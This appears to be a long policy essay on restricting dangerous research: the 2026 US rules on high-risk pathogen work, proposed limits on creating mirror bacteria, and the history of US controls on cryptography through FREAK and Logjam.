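Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, a panel at their institution assesses the risks and benefits. The proposal then goes to a new national review board, which must make sure the project includes no prohibited research. Applicants must change any prohibited experiment, because extra precautions do not make it eligible. Purely computational work, including using software to design new agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a government list of concern.

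The policy is less clear about benefits. It forbids the outcomes, but under a footnote, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against its risks. The policy does not specify whether a large enough benefit would take a project out of the forbidden category. Projects whose potential benefits exceed their risks can also get a fast review in emergencies or for national security reasons.

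The review board is supposed to prevent agencies from approving their own projects. Its members will be government officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and their names will be public. It should normally finish a review within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not dangerous, which could catch projects that the 2017 system would have missed. But the agencies that fund the research set up the board, and it can only make recommendations to them.

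A scientist who discovers that a funded project may have crossed into restricted research must stop the work immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's too. Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for money.

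### The wait for guidance

The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to explain how they will apply it. Elsewhere it gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their own missions, without defining how this differs from the explanation. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance, and there was no sign of it by early December.

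The delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, which continues until the guidance is out and the review board exists. The board was due in October, but there has been no clear sign that it has been set up either.

### How tuberculosis research was caught

The NIH suspended about 40 projects in the summer of 2025. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis and said that the NIH had flagged another 172 grants in a letter for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so few scientists expect a laboratory strain to cause a sudden pandemic. A broad definition easily covers tuberculosis research because scientists often make the bacterium resistant to a drug to learn how the drug works, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes.

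Some of the other projects studied antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to fight infection, and did not use pathogens directly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

The wording of the order was only part of the cause. Staff at the NIH's infectious disease institute had listed every project that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. In a statement reposted as OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH said the staff had "inappropriately" made that assessment and that its principal deputy director had ordered them to submit the full list. The agency called the pause temporary and said a final decision on each project would follow. More than a year later the projects were still on hold, so scientists whose work may turn out to be harmless have been delayed about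 as long as the voluntary H5N1 pause lasted.

### The dispute over the definitions

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, argues that the public should be able to refuse the risk. When Trump signed the 2025 order, Bhattacharya said, "The conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics," and added that a leak could cause one (Reason, 2025). ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the new rules replace several complex and subjective policies with a single clear standard and are not meant to impede basic or applied research. According to its text, the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

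Lipsitch thinks the policy's wording leaves too much to whoever applies it, though he had wanted tighter controls for more than a decade and had cautiously supported the 2025 order. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon 2026), he says the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The unexplained footnote on benefits supports his view, since an official who gave it great weight could approve an experiment like Fouchier's, while one who ignored it could reject routine work on drug resistance.

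Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and believes the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The text contains little evidence of that intention, but a chill is likely anyway, because a scientist who wrongly calls a project safe could lose five years of funding, far more than they would lose by dropping it or referring it for review. Gronvall also objects that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy makes some allowance for this by excluding outcomes that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. But it also allows penalties for failing to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated.

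The American Society for Microbiology wants the country to invest in laboratory facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat disease, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Better laboratories would reduce accidents, but they would not stop anyone from misusing published results.

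Bhattacharya's argument about consent is strong for a virus that could spread worldwide, because people far from the laboratory would share the danger without having agreed to it. It is a much weaker reason to suspend work on tuberculosis or antibodies. The 2014 pause was easier to defend on this point because it covered only three groups of viruses, though a list can miss a pathogen that nobody thought to include.

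### Private money and foreign laboratories

A rule that works by threatening to withhold money has little force against a laboratory that does not need it. In 2022 Boston University faced criticism for an experiment that combined parts of two variants of the Covid-19 virus. Its officials said the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the study, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

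The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous research on its premises that others fund, and report it every year. The policy "strongly" encourages the institution to stop such work but does not clearly require it to. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report, though it may find it harder to get a federal grant or contract later. Stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law, according to the policy, which leaves that question to a working group. Several bills before Congress propose independent review or a ban, but these would cover only federally funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*.

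The government has even less control over research abroad. The new policy refuses to fund work in countries of concern, but it cannot stop those countries from paying for the work themselves. In 2013 a Chinese team published a study of hybrids between H5N1 and a human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) warns that American limits may give rivals a chance to move ahead, including in work with hostile uses. That is possible, but a rival's interest in a dangerous virus does not show that the United States would be safer making one too.

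A government that withdraws funding also loses some influence over the research. The American advisory board reviewed Fouchier's paper before publication because the NIH had helped pay for his work in Rotterdam. The board might never have seen the paper if he had relied entirely on European grants.

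## Mirror bacteria: limits proposed before the technology exists

The flu experiments of 2011 caused alarm after two laboratories had done them. In December 2024, by contrast, 38 scientists called for a ban on making a bacterium from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, which nobody yet knows how to do. Some of them had spent years working towards making such a bacterium.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

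Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one to match the other. Chemists call this chirality, or handedness. Life almost always uses only one form of each molecule. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the building blocks of DNA and RNA are right-handed.

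Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that breaks down an ordinary protein usually cannot bind to the mirror version, much as a right hand does not fit a left-hand glove. Drug developers hope to exploit this, because a medicine made of mirror proteins should last longer in the body and be less likely to provoke an immune reaction.

In a mirror bacterium, every protein, gene and sugar would be the mirror image of its normal form. The parts would still fit one another, so with suitable food the bacterium would grow and divide like an ordinary one. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

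Scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). Others thought their separateness from normal life would make them safe. In *Regenesis*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. Church later signed the 2024 warning. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Public funders in China and Europe also supported related work.

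### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) begins its case against mirror bacteria with infection. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system usually kills them. But immune systems depend heavily on the shapes of molecules. Immune cells normally cut foreign proteins into pieces and display them, which helps start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked inside the body. It might also infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants, since it would not need the adaptations that ordinary germs use to get past each host's defences.

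Outside the body, viruses and larger microbes keep ordinary bacteria in check. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes might be unable to digest it. It would be able to use less of the available food than its rivals, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think these are common enough to support it in many environments. It could then spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies and keep infecting new hosts.

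Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance found only in laboratories, much as the Asilomar conference proposed for *E. coli*. Adamala and colleagues argue that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that someone else could deliberately remove it. New medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout nature.

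The scientists write that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, but they do not predict a catastrophe. They say that most of them were sceptical at first. They conclude that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary.

Some scientists think the danger is smaller. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia in Japan where researchers discussed the warning. Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, pointed out that mirror bacteria could not exchange genes with natural ones and would therefore adapt slowly. He estimated that a strain unable to make certain essential compounds would probably die out before it evolved the ability to make them. A theoretical physicist guessed that a single escaped organism would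 have almost no chance of surviving.

These arguments are reassuring about a small leak of a weak strain. But a mirror bacterium would be as robust as the ordinary strain its makers copied, and anyone who wanted to do harm could copy a hardy strain and release many cells.

The prediction about immune systems is easier to question. Ireland notes that the immune system may recognise more of a mirror bacterium than the warning suggests, because certain sugars that help it tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, wants laboratories to test this. They could begin with individual mirror molecules, without building an organism.

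A mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away. Scientists have not yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which puts the likely wait at ten to 30 years. One leading researcher at a Japanese symposium thought even 100 years might not be enough.

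### Which steps to bar

Few people in the debate want to restrict individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The dispute is mainly about the steps between those molecules and a living cell, several of which have other uses.

Adamala and colleagues would bar any research that aims to create a mirror organism. They would also bar anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They suggest monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They want no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine and research, and they think most work on building ordinary cells should continue.

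Two of the signers, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, joined three other scholars in arguing that this was incomplete. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), they worry that some people will think the ban permits everything short of the last step, while others will think it forbids anything that might one day help to make a mirror cell, which could include all of biochemistry. The criticism is slightly harsh, because the warning did name a genome and a full set of proteins, though both would come late in the process.

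Evans and colleagues want a line that anyone can recognise. They model it on a distinction in gene editing that has guided researchers for 50 years, between changes that affect only the patient and changes that the patient's descendants would inherit. They consider five possible lines, two of which concern the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in every cell.

| Step to bar | Advantage | Drawback |
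|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Stops progress earliest | Sacrifices useful research on ordinary proteins and drugs |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Easy to recognise, and leaves most ordinary biology alone | Sacrifices an easier way to make mirror medicines |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Nothing counts as a cell without one | Very close to a mirror cell, and companies may have invested by then |
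| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | Targets uncontrolled growth, the source of the danger | Scientists have little reason to make a cell that cannot reproduce if they must stop there |
| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce outside the laboratory | Aims to keep the organism out of nature | Safeguards can fail, or someone can remove them |

They do not insist on any of these, but suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now.

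A mirror ribosome would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, which would help drug developers and bring a mirror cell closer. Speakers at a September 2025 workshop disagreed about how much closer, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Andrew Ellington thought the ribosome might be a red line because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider replied that large technical obstacles might remain, and Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

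Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but could accept one used for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once the equipment was on sale. At one of the Japanese symposia, a company's chief scientist said such a product would probably reach the market if customers wanted it, though the firm would probably sell only to authorised clients.

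Other proposals differ mainly in how much useful research they would give up for safety. A RAND scientist, replying to Evans and colleagues in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the foundational research themselves, so legitimate laboratories should stop well short of completing it. The scientist accepts that this may prevent some beneficial work. At a panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). David Gillum, Arthur Daemmrich and Kathleen Vogel propose "evidence gates", milestones agreed in advance at which experts would reassess the research. Their proposal, in a commentary accompanying the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, would let low-risk work proceed and restrict work on systems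 that copy themselves.

International bodies have so far offered only advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international talks to define red lines. A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is drafting policy recommendations. Its co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. Funders have moved faster. Several in the United States refuse to support creating mirror life, and the July 2026 federal policy bars funding for it. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of subjects that could be misused.

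### The case against an early ban

Much of the published opposition comes from Japan, where researchers developed the PURE system, a mixture of purified components that makes proteins outside a cell. A mirror version could be an important step towards a mirror cell. Yoshihiro Shimizu, the original developer of the PURE system, argued at the first symposium that restricting a science closes off discoveries nobody can predict, and that work towards mirror life should continue if scientists can contain it safely. Wataru Aoki, a biotechnologist, added that people can easily imagine a technology's risks early on but learn about its benefits only as it develops.

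Other participants warned that rules are hard to remove, citing the regulation of genetically modified organisms. Scientists had pressed governments to let that work proceed, but scientists themselves are asking for limits on mirror bacteria, so citizens and governments are unlikely to speak up for the research. Koichi Mikami, a social scientist, doubted that countries would agree on common rules, because each has an economic reason to keep its own as lenient as possible.

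By the end of the first symposium, most of the researchers saw no problem with creating mirror cells that people could control, such as fragile artificial ones, as long as laboratories contained them rigorously. Most also resisted a red line that might prohibit their own work. Some of the biologists at Asilomar had similarly thought that other people's experiments were more dangerous than their own.

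The objection that a ban would sacrifice benefits is weak against a ban on mirror bacteria, because chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. Symposium participants suggested that a self-copying mirror PURE system could provide many of the benefits without a full organism. The objection is much stronger against a ban on the mirror ribosome, which such a system would need.

### Collingridge's dilemma

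In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects most attempts to govern new technology. Early on, people can change or stop a technology fairly easily, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

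Mirror life is an extreme case because acting late might achieve nothing, whereas with the car it was just expensive. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unknown "unless it comes into being". But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, and they expect few reliable signs beforehand.

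Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover and correct easily. By that reasoning, banning the organism is the safer choice, since governments can lift a ban but nobody could recall a microbe that had spread through the wild. The Japanese researchers are right that lifting a ban may be difficult, though the United States loosened its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years. The same reasoning favors a pause for review at the mirror ribosome over a permanent ban, because the ribosome cannot spread by itself and has more obvious uses.

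Tests on mirror molecules could also ease the dilemma by showing how immune systems respond before anyone builds a mirror organism. Researchers would learn much less from them about whether a whole bacterium could survive in soil or the sea.

### An agreement nobody has been able to break

Agreement that no one should create a complete mirror organism has come quickly. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. That year, two of the scientists behind the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no one still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal.

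Restraint is easier here because very few people have had to give anything up. Mirror bacteria have no customers, and no company or government department depends on them. NTI's *Risky Business* cites this lack of practical benefit as one reason to set rules early. A few scientists did abandon work they cared about, including a University of Minnesota geneticist who had found the project thrilling but began to argue against it after seeing the evidence of danger.

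Mirror bacteria also have little military appeal, because a microbe that infected most species would threaten the attacker's own people and crops. But Kalra and colleagues note that some governments or scientists might reject the warning, trust their own safeguards or believe they could control mirror life as a weapon. An extremist group might want the indiscriminate harm.

The international ban on human cloning, which someone at one of the Japanese symposia cited as a rare one that had held, is a poor precedent because hardly anyone wanted to clone people. For the same reason, the agreement on mirror life is weak evidence that research can be restrained. Szilard's plan for secrecy failed in 1939 when a rival laboratory had both the means and a reason to publish. Scientists who promise not to make mirror bacteria have never had both the means and a reason to make them. By the time anyone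 does, the work may be cheaper, and the people able to do it may never have made that promise.

Kalra and colleagues want the United States to cooperate openly with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Secrecy could encourage a race, much as belief in a hidden American programme helped Soviet scientists justify their own biological weapons. Scientists will probably have to decide whether to build a mirror ribosome before they face that decision about a mirror bacterium, since one laboratory has already made parts of the ribosome and drug developers would have a use for a complete one.

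## Cryptography: why governments failed to contain a civilian technology

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and cryptography is the science of designing such methods. By the late 1990s millions of people relied on encryption, often without knowing it, whereas nobody yet has a use for mirror bacteria. From the 1970s to 2000 the US government tried to limit what researchers published about cryptography and what companies sold abroad. It soon lost control of the research, but its export rules kept encryption weak in many ordinary products for years.

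### Why banks and spies need the same encryption

The National Security Agency (NSA) reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. For decades after the Second World War, its work hardly affected civilians because governments were almost the only customers for serious cryptography. Computers created civilian demand for it. Two people on the telephone can recognise each other's voices, but a bank's computer needs cryptography to confirm who sent a payment order and that nobody altered it.

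Officials tried to separate civilian encryption systems from military ones by strength. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that this failed because a bank moving a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as a government needs for its top secrets, and both can run it on the same kind of office computer.

Until the 1970s, practical difficulties also kept civilians from using encryption. The sender and receiver had to share a secret key in advance, often by courier, which an embassy could manage but a shop with a million customers could not.

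In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working at Stanford, published a way for two strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. The strangers choose two public numbers, a prime $p$ and a base $g$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends the other the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The other does the same with a secret number $b$. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by $p$. Both get the same result, $g^{ab} \bmod p$.

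With $p = 23$, $g = 5$ and secrets of 6 and 15, the two parties send each other 8 and 19, and both compute 2 as their shared key. An eavesdropper could work out the secrets from numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with primes hundreds of digits long on the computers of the time.

A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, which gives each user a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and a private key that decrypts them. RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method, both forms of public-key cryptography, made secure communication between strangers practical. Their inventors were academics with no access to secret work. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had found Diffie and Hellman's method only two years before they did and RSA only four years before the MIT team, and kept both secret until 1997.

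### Pressure on researchers, 1977 to 1982

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that it had tried to suppress the work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead and the government did nothing. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally.

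The government also used secrecy orders on patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and in 1978 the Patent Office threatened him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. It gave no reason or end date and did not tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, officials lifted both orders within months.

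The NSA also tried to restrain cryptography research through grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much academic research, had agreed in 1977 to show the agency its cryptography proposals but kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Rivest and Adleman, saying that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for support instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The NSF funded both men. It required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different ones.

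A nine-member group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and be free to ignore the agency's advice. Only Davida dissented, fearing that voluntary review would become compulsory.

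By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since journal reviewers would see a paper at the same time as the agency. Something similar happened in 1989. The agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

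Wallerstein counts only a few dozen cryptographers at the time, publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The recombinant DNA field was also small, which helped its moratorium, but leading biologists had proposed that moratorium because they were worried about their own experiments. Most cryptographers thought that publishing made people safer, and the NSA could not show them its evidence to the contrary.

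### Export licences and 40-bit keys

Diffie and Landau argue that the government soon saw that it could control the use of cryptography even if it could not control the research. Congress never seriously considered restricting encryption inside the United States, so officials relied on export law.

The law classed encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was hard for companies that sold through dealers. Approval took weeks or months. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere, whereas the rules for ordinary dual-use goods required them to consider foreign supply.

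In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month by trying one key after another. The table applies that speed to longer keys.

| Key length | Where it was used or allowed | Time for a 1992 personal computer to try every key |
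|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick export approval from 1992 | 1 month |
| 56 bits | US government standard from 1977, freer export from 1998 | 5,500 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper chip, 1993 | 92 billion years |
| 128 bits | What customers expected by the late 1990s | 26 trillion trillion years |

Purpose-built machines were much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used one costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government relaxed export controls on 56-bit products two months later, but by then customers already wanted stronger encryption.

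Export limits also weakened the encryption in products sold at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Maintaining a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was worse. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but many Americans used the 40-bit export version because it was easier to download.

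### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone chip meant to give people strong encryption while keeping the government able to listen to calls. The chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call it also sent a block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of that call's key. Two federal agencies each held half of the number needed to decrypt the copy. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, obtain both halves and decrypt the call.

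In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then talk with strong encryption that the police could not unlock. This flaw was fixable. The bigger problem was that hardly anyone used Clipper, which the government had adopted as a voluntary standard. Few people wanted to pay for a telephone whose keys the government held, and foreign buyers had even less reason to.

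Officials then allowed companies to export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if the companies promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government gave up this policy before the two years had passed.

### How the export controls gave way

By then strong encryption was available to anyone with an internet connection. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt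 the program legally.

Foreign programmers did not need American exports, because the important methods were in published papers. Two Australians wrote SSLeay, a free package for encrypting web traffic that later became OpenSSL, one of the most widely used security programs in the world. In a 1999 survey, a team led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

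American companies complained that they were losing sales to these products, and the growth of online shopping made the complaint more persuasive. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Academies report requested by Congress, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The report's 16-member panel included many former officials. Thirteen members had security clearances, so the government could not easily reply that they had not seen the secret evidence. Late in 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods. Many of the licensing staff moved too, and exporters still needed permission.

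The administration also tried to make the limits international. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to keep controls on mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country applied the agreement as it chose. Reports about Echelon, an American-led network for intercepting communications, then convinced many Europeans that they needed protection from the United States.

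A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives by September 1999, when the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau think it did so to keep control that a new law would have taken away. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export widely sold products of any key length after a single technical review, and programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks remained under tighter control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but he found no support in the Bush administration or Congress and gave up within weeks.

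### What the courts settled

Accounts of these events often credit Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit with freeing encryption. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the rules restricted ciphers but not hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string that can be used to check for errors. He wrote Snuffle, a program less than four printed pages long, to show how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish the program, his instructions in English or his academic paper. It later said the paper was exempt.

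Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking, which the US Constitution rarely allows. After the transfer to the Commerce Department, she also ruled against the new rules. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit appeal judges agreed with her. They objected that officials had unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that no court could review their refusals. The third, Thomas Nelson, replied that most people want encryption code for what it does, not for any ideas it expresses.

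The majority called its decision narrow. It took no position on whether the Constitution protects object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It also left open whether the government could block a publication that posed a direct and immediate threat to national security, since the government had not claimed that Snuffle did.

The court withdrew even this narrow ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003, because Patel found that he no longer had standing to sue.

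Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable decision. Officials had let him export a printed chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution protects source code as speech. It added that national security can outweigh that protection and sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

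Junger's case therefore established, for the four states in that circuit, that source code has some protection. The Supreme Court never heard either case, and no lasting decision settled whether the government may require a licence to publish source code. Mark and Scher make the same point about *Bernstein* when they consider whether the government could restrict AI research. The lawsuits probably still influenced the government, which risked losing in the Supreme Court if it kept defending the old rules.

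### What the controls achieved

Export controls on cryptography mattered most between about 1995, when web browsers began to include encryption, and 2000. They probably delayed strong encryption by about five years for ordinary web users, and by less for anyone willing to install PGP or a foreign product. Diffie and Landau write that the controls prevented the wide use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force, but this overstates their effect, because few civilians wanted encryption for most of that time.

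Web encryption also spread slowly because website owners found it expensive and awkward to set up. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection did not reach half until early 2017.

Even a few years of delay could be very valuable to the NSA. Its equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, and widespread encryption interfered with that selection even when the keys were weak enough to break later. Wallerstein adds that publications could warn foreign governments that their codes were vulnerable or help them attack American ones. Governments replace cipher machines slowly, and in 1982 the United States still used some designed soon after the Second World War.

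The best public evidence of what the agencies stood to lose is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had many of the machines weakened so they could read the messages. Customers with access to good published cryptography had less need to trust such a supplier. But Crypto AG gave the agencies access to particular governments' messages without weakening everyone's web browser. The intelligence gained from the export rules is still secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the harm the rules did.

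### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm came after the rules had ended. In the 1990s, the engineers who designed the protocols that encrypt web traffic included "export-grade" options so that American products could communicate legally with foreign customers. Many website operators left these options on long after 2000.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection asked the website for an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits. (Public keys must be much longer than the keys in the table to give the same protection.) Because of a bug, many browsers accepted the weak key though they had not asked for one. The attacker could then break it and read or change what passed between the browser and the website. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys.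 The NSA's own website was vulnerable, and researchers broke its key for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

Two months later another team announced Logjam, which did the same to the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. This time the fault was in the protocol itself, since a website's digital signature did not cover the choice between normal and export-grade encryption. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that after a week of calculations for each of two 512-bit primes, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Most of the websites that allowed export-grade keys shared those two primes. The attack worked against 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites that used encryption.

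Browser makers fixed both flaws quickly, and nobody has shown that criminals used them on a large scale. An attacker had to control part of the network between the user and the website, which is easier for a government than for an ordinary thief. Programmers and website operators share the blame, because they had 15 years to remove the old options. But those options existed only because of the export rules, and they endangered people whose software supported much stronger encryption.

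### Access to encrypted data in 2026

Governments now mostly accept strong encryption but still want a way to read particular people's data, as they did with Clipper. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers. In August American officials said Britain had dropped the demand, but newspapers reported in October that it had issued a new order limited to British users. The European Commission planned to publish a roadmap in 2026 on technology for lawful access to encrypted data.

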